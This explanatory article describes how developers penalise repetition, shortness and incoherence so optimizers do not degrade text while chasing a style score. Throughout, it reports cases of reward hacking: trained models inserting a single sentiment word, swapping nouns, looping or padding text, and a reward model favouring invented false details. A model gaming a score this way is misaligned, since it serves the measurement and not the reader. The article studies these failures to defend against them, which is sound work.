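# Penalties that keep an optimizer from degrading text to raise a style score

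## What is being optimized, and with what tools?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make a model write in a particular style, developers often use a second program that tries changes to the model, scores the resulting text, and keeps whatever raises the score. Text that loops, stops after a few words or makes no sense can score higher than good prose in the same style, so a program that searches only for high scores will keep changes that produce it. To prevent this, developers commonly measure those defects too and subtract them from the score.

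A typical case is training a model to imitate a novelist. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a model to write like Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. The model has 8 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. During training, each copy received a plot outline and a passage from one of its author's novels, then wrote a story of 1,200 to 1,500 words. A scoring model compared the story with the passage, and the training algorithm changed the weights to make high-scoring stories more likely. On ten plots kept out of this stage of training, the Austen copy reached an average style score of 0.984 out of 1, while GPT-oss-120B, an off-the-shelf model about fifteen times the size, reached 0.521. Because the same scoring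 model guided the training and produced these figures, they show only that training achieved a high score, not whether readers would find the stories Austen-like.

### The style score

The style score S is an automatically computed number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a text shows the wanted style. It usually comes from a classifier, a comparison of embeddings, or another language model acting as judge.

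A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples, such as passages by Austen and passages by her contemporaries. Given a new text, it outputs the probability that the text belongs with the Austen passages, which can serve directly as S. But the classifier learns whatever separates the two groups, and a character's name may separate them as well as a turn of phrase does.

A style embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Its makers train the network so that texts by one author get similar lists whatever their topic. To compare two texts, one treats the lists as arrows u and v and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

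cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity treats two embeddings as arrows. It multiplies their lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) uses three such embeddings (LUAR, Style-CAV and StyleDistance) to check how close a rewritten text has come to a target author and how far it has moved from its source.

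With one general-purpose embedding, Liu and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.720 for pairs of texts by the same author and 0.664 for pairs by different authors, a difference that gives an optimizer little guidance. After they trained the embedding further on pairs of literary passages, the averages were 0.679 and 0.273. For reporting, they also rescaled the raw similarities so that anything at or below the 25th percentile of different-author pairs counts as 0 and anything at or above the 75th percentile of same-author pairs counts as 1. A text can therefore score 1 without being a perfect match.

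Topic also affects these numbers. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well four ways of representing text separated same-student pairs from different-student pairs, using 319 forum posts by 30 students. StyleDistance did best, with a t-statistic (a measure of how clearly two groups differ) of 34.7. An embedding built to capture meaning came second at 30.3, ahead of a rival style embedding at 26.0. Li and colleagues think the meaning embedding probably did well because students tend to post within the same course, so each student's posts share a subject. An optimizer that tries to raise such a score may therefore get part of its gain by matching the author's topics.

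A language model acting as judge gets a description of the wanted style and the text, and returns a number, so it can score any style that one can describe. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the judge returns a concept score from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present), which becomes S after division by 100. The scale is rather arbitrary. When three different judge models scored the same 88,000 responses, their mean concept scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1. They agreed much better on which settings produced more of the trait, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. Only the ordering matters for a search on S alone, but once penalties are subtracted from the score, the spread of the judge's numbers matters too.

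### Three kinds of optimizer

An optimizer, here, is any procedure that changes a model's weights, activations or prompt to raise a score.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Liu and colleagues used a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of stories (sixteen in their case), and the scoring model rates each one. GRPO compares each rating with the others in the group, then adjusts the weights slightly so that stories with above-average ratings become more probable and the rest less so. These adjustments accumulate over 1,800 training prompts per author, and the resulting model writes differently whatever the prompt. Because GRPO uses only the scorer's number, it reinforces a highly rated story whether the rating came from better pastiche or from a quirk of the scorer.

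Activation steering leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model runs. The model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To find a style direction, as *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes, researchers average the activations for texts in the wanted style, average those for contrasting styles, and subtract the second average from the first. During generation they add a multiple of the result:

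h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer, v for the style direction, α (alpha) for the steering coefficient, and h′ ("h prime") for the altered activations that the model then uses. A larger α strengthens the style but, as Tran and colleagues note, may reduce fluency or distort the content. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that a single vector per layer shifts every token in the same way, regardless of what the model is writing at that point.

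The remaining task is to find a good layer and coefficient. The simplest method is a grid search, which tries evenly spaced values. For one method of building directions, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and settled on 1; for three others the grid ran up to 24, and 20 worked best on most models. A coefficient evidently means little apart from the direction it multiplies. Grid searches also take many runs. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a full sweep over layers and coefficients took 110 steered runs, while choosing the layer beforehand from the geometry of the activations took 5 and recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Those improvements were in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where a model has little opportunity to ramble.

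Robertson and colleagues replace the grid with a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. After some initial trials, TPE divides the settings tried so far into a better group and a worse group, and estimates how densely each covers the space of possible settings. It then tries a setting where the better group is dense and the worse group is sparse, records the result, and repeats. The researchers ran 50-trial searches over all layers and nine coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5, using three random seeds. They count 63 layers in Gemma 3 27B, which gives 567 possible combinations, so 50 trials can test fewer than a tenth of them. On that model, TPE needed about 15 trials on average to overtake the fixed-interval grid. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the most consistent directions reduced the number of trials needed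 to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2 across three models.

The quantity that TPE maximizes in this work is a utility, U:

U(ℓ, α) = ½ (concept score + coherence)

The letter ℓ stands for the layer. For each setting, the steered model answers 100 test questions, a judge model gives every answer both scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and U is the average over all the answers. On the coherence scale, 0 means the text is not valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means the answer shows a clear grasp of the question, even if its content is wrong. Robertson and colleagues included coherence because, for most of their concepts, high coefficients made the model express the trait strongly but also made the output degenerate. Their twenty concepts range from "humorous" and "professional" to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the study is more relevant to tone and subject matter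 than to an individual author's style.

Automatic prompt search changes only the instructions. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) reproduces several hand-written prompts for style imitation, including one that tells the model to emulate a human author and attend to vocabulary, sentence structure, punctuation, idiom and mood. A prompt optimizer starts from a prompt like this and rewrites it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the outputs, their scores and any written feedback from the scorer. A language model uses these to propose a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further revision. The pool keeps prompts that do best on particular examples as well as the overall leader, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.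 Over six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The tasks included mathematics, question answering and instruction following. None tested style, but the method accepts any score from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues used GEPA to lower style similarity rather than raise it. They wanted a prompt that turns a student's forum post into bullet points without the student's writing style. Their objective rewards bullets that keep the post's meaning, and subtracts 0.6 times the remaining style similarity and 0.4 times a length penalty, which starts once the bullets exceed 30% of the post's length.

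### Reward hacking and the composite objective

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score stands for. Liu and colleagues considered this risk when choosing among four scoring models. They favoured one that seldom gave high similarity scores to texts by different authors, because an optimizer can exploit such false positives. They also acknowledge that using only fifty plots may encourage repeated high-scoring structures, such as similar openings. In a style task, reward hacking can also degrade the text more crudely, making it too short, repetitive or incoherent to serve its reader.

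Training on style alone does not reliably produce a closer style match. *AuthorMix* (2026) uses GRPO to train a system that rewrites texts in an author's style. In a comparison on twenty source-target pairs covering two target authors, training for style alone reached a style similarity of 0.11, while training that rewarded both style and meaning preservation reached 0.15. This is thin evidence, but it counts against the idea that every other term in the objective must reduce style similarity.

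The basic remedy is to have the optimizer maximize a composite objective, J:

J = S − Σ λᵢPᵢ

Read aloud, this is "J equals S minus the sum of lambda-i times P-i". Each Pᵢ is a guardrail penalty, a number between 0 and 1 that increases as one defect of the text gets worse, and the small i numbers the defects. Each λᵢ (lambda) is a penalty weight, the number of points subtracted from the style score when that penalty is 1. Σ (sigma) means adding up the products for all the defects. If the repetition penalty is 0.5 and its weight is 0.4, repetition takes 0.2 off the style score.

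Published objectives that look different are often nearly equivalent. Dividing both scores in the TPE utility by 100 and defining incoherence P as 1 minus coherence gives U = ½(S + 1 − P), where S is the style score. The factor of a half and the constant don't affect which setting scores highest, so maximizing U is the same as maximizing S − P, a composite objective with a single penalty of weight 1. Liu and colleagues add rewards instead of subtracting penalties, using 0.6 times style, plus 0.3 times narrative quality, plus 0.1 times completeness, which covers length and a required closing line. Dividing by 0.6 shows that losing a full point of narrative quality lowers the objective as much as losing half a point of raw style similarity, and losing a full point of completeness lowers it as much as losing about 0.17. The penalty weights across the two objectives therefore differ by up to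 a factor of six, and choosing them well is a separate problem.

Suppose an optimizer has to choose among the following five texts. The texts and their numbers are invented. Text A is the sort of thing the model would write before any optimization.

| Text | Style score S | Repetition | Shortness | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain text | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B, good stylized text | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
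| C, looping text | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 |
| D, fragment | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| E, word salad | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 |

A reader who asked for the style wants B, which has clearly more of it than A and is nearly as clean. An optimizer that maximizes S alone picks C, the text that repeats itself. D and E have the next-highest scores, and B is fourth of the five. C, D and E can score well because a style score may measure the marks of a style but not whether the text around them works. With every penalty weight set to 1 for illustration, J is 0.63 for B, 0.55 for A, 0.08 for C, 0 for D and −0.02 for E.

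## Why can degraded text earn a high style score?

In the invented example, a looping text, a fragment and a word salad all scored higher on style than a good imitation. Five mechanisms can produce such scores. Experiments on style or related properties directly support two of them. The first is that many scores don't measure whether a text makes sense, and the second is that strong steering damages a model's writing, often without lowering the score. Evidence for the other three comes from reward models, translation metrics and simple arithmetic, so they are plausible for style scores but not demonstrated.

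### The score does not measure sense

Degraded text can earn a high style score because the score often deliberately excludes writing quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) has raters judge how strongly a response expresses a concept while ignoring grammar, repetition and awkward phrasing, which are rated separately. A concept counts just as much in a list as in a paragraph, and a response earns credit even if it forces the concept into an unrelated topic. Separate ratings make sense for research, because a single score combining concept and fluency would hide which of them had changed. But an optimizer that receives only the concept score isn't penalized for producing a list of catchphrases.

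Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured how far the two can drift apart. They steered thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The targets were topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability (how simple the language is). Steering coefficients ran from −5 to 5, and most settings used 250 articles. To check their automatic measures, the researchers also had a language model judge a set of summaries steered for readability, on scales from 0 to 1:

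| Steering coefficient | Readability model's score | Judged simplicity | Judged fluency | Judged faithfulness to the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

An optimizer that searched these settings for the best readability score would choose a coefficient of 2, where fluency has fallen by more than half. If it used judged simplicity instead, coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5 would tie, so the score would not favor the one that produces fluent summaries. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for steering a model towards seven kinds of question. The score for matching the wanted kind rose with the coefficient for all seven, but ratings of fluency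 and format fell at large coefficients.

An optimizer exploited this gap in a 2020 study. In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting trained GPT-2, an early language model, to reverse the sentiment of reviews while keeping their content. A classifier rewarded the right sentiment, and a similarity measure rewarded closeness to the original. When the researchers left out their two rewards for natural-sounding text, the model trained on Yelp reviews put one emotional word in front of the sentence and changed little or nothing else, producing outputs like "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress". The classifier accepted 95.2% of the outputs as having the target sentiment, but 58.4% after the researchers deleted the first word of each.

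On Amazon reviews, the shortcut also destroyed the meaning. The word "game" appeared 7,548 times in the negative training reviews and 58 times in the positive ones, while "phone" was more common in the positive ones. The model therefore learned to swap these nouns in. A review of beef bolognese made "in the oven" became one of beef bolognese made "in the game", which pushed the classifier towards negative. The model's outputs reached 83.2% accuracy, while rewrites by people reached only 43.0%. A classifier with a different architecture also scored the model's outputs higher than the human ones, by 70.4% to 51.3%. Replacing the classifier would therefore not have solved the problem, because the imbalance was in the reviews.

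Liu, Neubig and Wieting countered the Yelp shortcut with a discriminator, a second classifier trained to distinguish the model's outputs from real reviews. With this and the fluency reward, deleting the first word lowered accuracy only from 94.2% to 88.2%. For Amazon, they kept retraining the sentiment classifier alongside the model. The final Amazon model scored 62.2%, well below the 79.9% of the rival system Tag&Gen, yet human raters scored its style slightly higher (2.09 against 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 3). The researchers also found that when a setting improved the automatic scores, people did not always judge the outputs better, so they read sample outputs before choosing their reward weights.

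### Averaging over words favours fragments and loops

Suppose that a score is simply the share of a text's words that are typical of Austen, and that "exceedingly" and "vexed" are the only typical words in the following sentence:

*She was exceedingly vexed to find the carriage already gone.*

Two of the sentence's ten words are markers, so it scores 2/10 = 0.2. The fragment "Exceedingly vexed" scores 2/2 = 1, although it has no more of Austen's style than the sentence and no longer mentions the carriage.

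The same thing happens when words have graded scores. If a text of n words has the average score S, and one deletes a word with the score s, then

new average = S + (S − s) / (n − 1)

Deleting any word that scores below the average therefore raises the average. Removing "the", which scores 0, raises the example's score from 0.2 to about 0.22. An optimizer that keeps going will delete all eight ordinary words and reach a score of 1. A minimum length does not remove the incentive, because the optimizer can repeat "exceedingly vexed" to reach any length and still score 1.

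If a score instead adds up hits without dividing by length, the sentence and the fragment tie at 2, and the long loop beats both. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports a related case from emotion recognition, where a model names the emotions a person expresses. The reward ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and each one was another chance to match the correct answer. The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words.

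One of the topic scores that Braun and colleagues used is this kind of average, the share of a summary's tokens that match the topic's most typical words. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters summarizing news, it doubled from 0.06 without steering to 0.12 at a coefficient of 2. But a summary that keeps to its topic would also score higher, so the increase does not prove that the averaging caused any damage. At a coefficient of 5, the topic scores fell as the text broke down, which suggests that broken text does not always consist of the right words. Style classifiers and embeddings rarely take a plain average of word scores. The arithmetic is certain for scores that do, but it is unclear how much of it applies to the others.

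### Scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text

A classifier that separates Austen from her contemporaries is trained only on grammatical English. Its training doesn't determine what score it should give a page of looping phrases, but it will still output one, which may be too low or too high. An optimizer compares many texts and keeps the highest-scoring one, so it will find the errors that are too high. If nine garbled texts score 0.2 and a tenth scores 0.9, the optimizer keeps the tenth, even though the average score is only 0.27.

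Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for such errors in a reward model, a model that scores responses and that developers train on examples of which responses people prefer. They chose Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a benchmark for reward models. A language model examined sample responses with their rewards and proposed features that might be raising the reward. Another language model then rewrote responses to add one feature while changing as little else as possible. For each feature A, the researchers calculated two averages over the resulting pairs:

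R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the judge in place of human readers. A feature counts as a bias if R is above 0 and J is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model scores the feature favorably and the judge rates it unfavorably. The program varied the most promising features and tested them again over several rounds. For the final test, three models from different companies did the rewriting, so that one model's way of rewriting could not explain the result. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

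In responses to questions about politics, putting three spaces between words raised the reward by 0.41 on average during the search, although the judge preferred those versions only 3% of the time. Triple spacing also raised the reward on most conversational topics, but not all. None of the ordinary responses that the researchers sampled had triple spacing, which is consistent with the reward model having been trained on little such text, but Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation. Doubled words lowered the reward by 0.76 and spelling mistakes lowered it by 0.40, so this reward model would put some pressure on an optimizer to avoid at least simple repetition.

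Invented content earned a much larger bonus. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding specific false details raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred the result in only 15.6% of pairs. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation here, since a confident, detailed answer looks much like a good one. The reward seems not to have depended on whether the details were true.

These results may not apply to style scores, for two reasons. Skywork-V2-8B scores general quality, so a style classifier may have quite different biases. Wang and colleagues also point out that a language model may never learn to exploit some biases, because the text that would exploit them is too far from anything it normally writes. Braun and colleagues do show that scores for stylistic properties become erratic on broken text, though not that they are generally too high. When they combined steering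 with prompting and used a steering coefficient above 2, their two readability models gave conflicting scores for the complexity of the summaries, and scores for properties they were not steering changed unpredictably.

### Counting faults favours shorter text

Some judges start from full marks and deduct points for each fault, such as a modern idiom in an Austen pastiche. If the deduction doesn't depend on the length of the text, a longer text of equal quality loses more. For example, if a judge deducts 4 points out of 100 per fault and wrongly flags one sentence in ten, a flawless sentence loses 0.4 points on average and a flawless story of fifty sentences loses 20. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, also has its judge deduct up to 8 points for a serious failure that the other criteria miss.

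Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested this effect in machine translation, using automatic metrics that estimate a translation's quality without comparing it to a correct version. They took professional translations from English into ten languages and, for each document, scored the first segment (one or two sentences), then the first two together, and so on up to five. Because they treated the translations as error-free, the scores should have stayed level as text was added. In every language, all six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100. For one metric, the researchers traced the problem to training data with few long, error-free examples, and adjusting for length during training largely fixed it.

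Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of longer wording when the content stays the same. They compared a shorter and a longer translation of the same passage, using 1,759 pairs that professional annotators had judged equal in quality. Metrics trained to score translations favored the shorter version in 50% to 60% of cases, averaged over languages. Two language models acting as judges showed almost no preference, and a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, favored the shorter version in only about 41% of cases. The experiment with growing passages is a closer parallel to a style optimizer that cuts a story to a fragment, because both change the amount of content. However, that experiment concerned translation errors, and no judge in the study scored style.

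Many reward models instead favor longer text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2026 which found that reward models' scores correlate with length regardless of content quality. An optimizer working against such a model will tend to pad its text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that added penalties during training as it detected new faults. For creative writing, these included one at step 15 for garbled fragments and one at step 45 for stories that ran past 2,500 words through repeated epilogues. Whether an optimizer produces text that is too short or too long thus depends on the score, so a developer who guards only against fragments may still get padded text.

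### Strong steering damages the writing itself

A defect can also appear without raising the score. Steering with a large coefficient can push activations outside the range that the model's later layers learned to process. The model then produces a poor token, which becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes this drift and finds that, as the coefficient grows, the effect on the target property levels off while repetition and perplexity rise sharply. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and high values usually mean that the text is less fluent.

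Braun and colleagues observed two stages of damage. The model first invents facts that suit the steering direction, such as good news in a summary steered towards positive sentiment. At higher coefficients, it gets stuck repeating words associated with that direction. They measured the first stage by counting contradictions of the source in sets of 25 news summaries. With sentiment steering, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced 4 without steering, 10 at a coefficient of −1.5 and 9 at 1.5. The 8-billion-parameter model produced 1, 3 and 4 under the same conditions. Steering the smaller model for readability produced fewer contradictions, 7 and 5, against the same baseline of 4. These counts are small, but they suggest that a purely stylistic target distorts the facts less than a target like sentiment, which a model can often satisfy only by changing what happened.

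Text damaged in this way can still score high on style. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits, but coherence across all trials averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The gap may be smaller where steering worked, because those averages include imitations of public figures, which steering did badly.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the damage is a side effect. A model's activations can be pictured as an arrow, and steering changes both its direction and its length. In seven language models, the direction carried almost all the information about the concept. Changing the length while keeping the direction fixed still strongly affected perplexity, and a modest increase in length reduced the damage while barely altering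 the concept. The concept score comes from the activations rather than the finished text, but the result shows that at least some of the damage contributes nothing to the target.

Repairing the defect and scoring the text again shows whether the defect was a side effect or exploitation. When Liu, Neubig and Wieting deleted the first word of each Yelp output, the accuracy collapsed, so the score had depended on that word. If the score stays high after the repair, the defect was only a side effect, and another setting may give the same style with less damage. An optimizer given only the style score can't tell the two apart, so it will accept a side effect whenever a larger coefficient brings even a small gain in style.

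Reinforcement learning results are harder to classify because published studies often report the defect without this check. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from rubrics (lists of criteria that a judge applies) raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58, and strings of stray symbols appeared in the model's stories. The paper treats both as reward hacking but does not report whether cleaned-up stories would have scored lower, so the repetition could be a by-product of training. Another training scheme in the same study, which compared pairs of stories and used a gradual curriculum, lowered the repetition measure to 7.52, below the untrained model's value. Reinforcement learning evidently did not make the repetition inevitable, which gives some support to the view that the rubric scores encouraged it.

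## How are length, repetition and incoherence turned into penalties?

A guardrail penalty starts from a measurement, such as the number of words in a text, and converts it into a cost between 0 and 1. Most of the penalties below cost nothing until the measurement passes a threshold, then rise steadily to a maximum of 1:

P = min(1, max(0, (m − t) / w))

Here m is the measurement, t is the threshold, and w is how far m must exceed t for the penalty to reach 1. There is no penalty below t because good prose always contains some repetition and some surprising words, and an optimizer could otherwise gain points by removing them.

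*SimPOTrans* (2026), a method for training models that translate speech while the speaker is still talking, penalizes consecutive outputs that share too many word sequences. The penalty is the amount by which the overlap exceeds 0.65, so an overlap of 0.75 gets a penalty of 0.10 and an overlap of 0.60 gets none.

### Length

A length penalty usually has a band of acceptable lengths, with a floor L and a ceiling U. For a text of n words:

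- below the floor, P = 1 − n/L
- inside the band, P = 0
- above the ceiling, P = n/U − 1, up to a maximum of 1

With a minimum of 160 words, a 40-word text gets a penalty of 1 − 40/160 = 0.75 and a 150-word text gets 0.06. With a maximum of 400 words, a 600-word text gets a penalty of 0.5 and any text over 800 words gets 1.

The penalty only counts words, so a model can reach the floor by repeating itself. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with long written reasoning. To encourage it to keep thinking about hard questions, their reward deducted less for a long wrong answer than for a short one. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on those questions by repeating itself. It also used "alternatively" less often, a word the researchers counted as a sign of trying another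 approach.

*Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on training a medical reasoning model, reports the same behavior after introducing length-based rewards. Both teams responded with a repetition penalty. They had rewarded extra length well beyond any minimum, which created a stronger incentive to pad than a length band would. A band can still encourage repetition, though, because the easiest way to bring a 40-word text up to a 160-word minimum is to write it four times.

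### Repetition

The usual measure of repetition counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. With sequences of three words, or trigrams, the penalty is:

P = 1 − (number of distinct trigrams) / (total number of trigrams)

One penalty for repetition is 1 minus the fraction of a text's trigrams (three-word sequences) that are distinct. "The sea the sea the sea the sea" has six trigrams, but only two are distinct, "the sea the" and "sea the sea", so its penalty is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. In *OmniVL-Guard*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract this penalty from the reward while training a model to detect forged text, images and video. *Gazal-R1* also counts trigrams but applies a penalty only when repetition passes a threshold.

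Repeated single words would be a poor basis for the penalty because good writers reuse words too. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 49% of the words in Wikipedia articles had already appeared among the preceding 128. Repeated longer sequences distinguish human text from a malfunctioning model's much better. In passages of 100 words, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats averaged 0.6% for human text and 44.2% for a model that always chose the most probable next word. The share was 78.7% in one of that model's passages, which repeated "We're going to crash" to the end.

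Small variations lower the score considerably. Another passage had an athlete "named" to one team after another, with the date changing each time, and it scored only 0.277. A full paraphrase escapes altogether. Take these three sentences:

*She was exceedingly vexed. Her vexation was very great. Nothing could have vexed her more.*

Three sentences can make the same point without repeating a trigram, so a penalty on repeated trigrams would miss the repetition. Comparing the sentences' embeddings would probably catch it, but could also penalize a writer who develops one idea over several sentences.

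The measure also under-penalizes repetition in short texts. "Exceedingly vexed, exceedingly vexed" is pure repetition, but its two trigrams differ, so its penalty is zero. The loop about the sea gets a penalty of 0.67 at 8 words and 0.95 at 42. Ordinary text shows a similar effect. According to *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022), the share of distinct sequences falls sharply as texts get longer, even when the words come from the same distribution. A threshold that suits a 100-word reply will therefore be too strict for a 1,500-word story.

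Measures of repetition can be corrected for text length in two ways. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff with BREAD* (2023) divides its measures of redundancy by the lowest value possible for a text of the same length, with an adjustment for long documents, which never come close to that minimum. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) compares texts with others of equal length. It groups 800,000 model-written stories by word count and divides each group into tenths by diversity score. A new story's rank within its group then shows whether it is unusually repetitive for its length. I expect the comparison with real texts to be more useful here, since a theoretical minimum does not show how much repetition readers are used to.

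Repetition penalties can also penalize text that has nothing wrong with it, such as text with a refrain. A litany of ten lines, each with six new words followed by "good Lord, deliver us", has 98 trigrams. Of these, 18 repeat earlier ones, so the penalty is 0.18. Counting four-word sequences instead gives 0.09, about fifteen times the average that Welleck and colleagues found for human text of that length.

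A different measure separates refrains from loops more clearly. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) measures the longest passage that occurs more than once, as a share of the whole text. In the litany, this is the four-word refrain, or 0.04 of the text. In the loop about the sea, it is six of the eight words, or 0.75, if the two occurrences may overlap. But a loop that changes a word each time, like the athlete's dates, would again score low.

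In reinforcement learning, the effect of a penalty also depends on which part of the text it applies to. Yeo and colleagues found that their penalty worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens rather than the whole answer. They suggest that this made it easier for the model to learn what to avoid. This choice doesn't arise in a search over steering coefficients, which needs only one number per setting.

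### Incoherence

The standard automatic measure of incoherence is how improbable a text looks to a reference model, a second language model that doesn't change during the optimization. The reference model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm of each probability, averaging, and reversing the sign gives the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

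NLL = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.03 contributes about 3.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average:

perplexity = exp(NLL)

An average of 3.5 nats per token is a perplexity of about 33, equivalent to the reference model assigning equal probability to 33 possible tokens at each step.

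Suppose a text gets no penalty up to 3.5 nats, and the penalty then rises by 1/3.5 for each additional nat. Word salad at 6.0 nats, a perplexity of about 400, gets a penalty of (6.0 − 3.5)/3.5 = 0.71. At 7.0 nats the penalty reaches 1. A loop at 0.5 nats gets no penalty, because the reference model can predict nearly every word of it.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) provided the classic evidence that language models assign high probability to repetitive loops, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large continue web pages for up to 200 tokens, generating 5,000 passages with each of several methods of choosing the next token. They measured the passages' perplexity under GPT-2 itself and counted how many ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. The conversion to nats is not from the paper.

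| Method of writing | Perplexity | Nats per token | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (keeps the 16 most probable drafts) | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Random choice by probability | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Random choice among likely tokens only (nucleus sampling) | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

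Holtzman and colleagues found that the most probable text under a language model was far more repetitive than human writing. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones, each repetition made the next one more probable, which explains why a model has trouble leaving a loop. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a loop therefore falls as it continues.

A likelihood penalty needs a repetition penalty beside it, because on its own it rewards the optimizer for replacing word salad with a loop. Word salad at 6.0 nats receives a penalty of 0.71, and repeating a single phrase reduces that to zero. With a trigram penalty of equal weight, a long loop receives a penalty of more than 0.9, so the switch no longer lowers the total penalty. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences* (2025) confirms that the problem persisted after GPT-2. The looping outputs it studied had surprisingly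 low perplexity, and it concludes that perplexity alone is not enough to detect degenerate text.

Holtzman and colleagues argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible one. An optimizer could therefore also be penalized for text that is too predictable, say with a log-perplexity below 1 nat. But simple prose is predictable too. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a handful of generated passages and found the lowest perplexities in a repetitive passage and a well-formed one with very plain vocabulary and structure. A lower limit on perplexity could penalize both, whereas a trigram count would penalize only the repetitive one.

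High perplexity is also an unreliable sign of bad writing. In the same comparison, a short, well-formed passage that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest perplexity. New words always raise perplexity, especially in short sentences, where the reference model has little context.

Human writing can also score worse on perplexity than a model's. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite personal narratives and measured perplexity with a small version of GPT-2. The originals averaged 22.8, and the rewrites averaged 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A penalty that rises from zero would push an optimizer towards the rewrites, which have lower perplexity. A threshold of 3.5 nats would leave all four averages unpenalized, since their natural logarithms lie between 2.9 and 3.1.

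The most serious limitation of a perplexity penalty is that a text can be predictable from word to word and still make no sense as a whole. Nucleus sampling came closest on average to the perplexity of human text, yet in one of Holtzman and colleagues' examples it continued a news story about stranded whales by confusing them with birds. Detecting such a mistake requires a reader or model that can follow the story.

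### A language model as coherence judge

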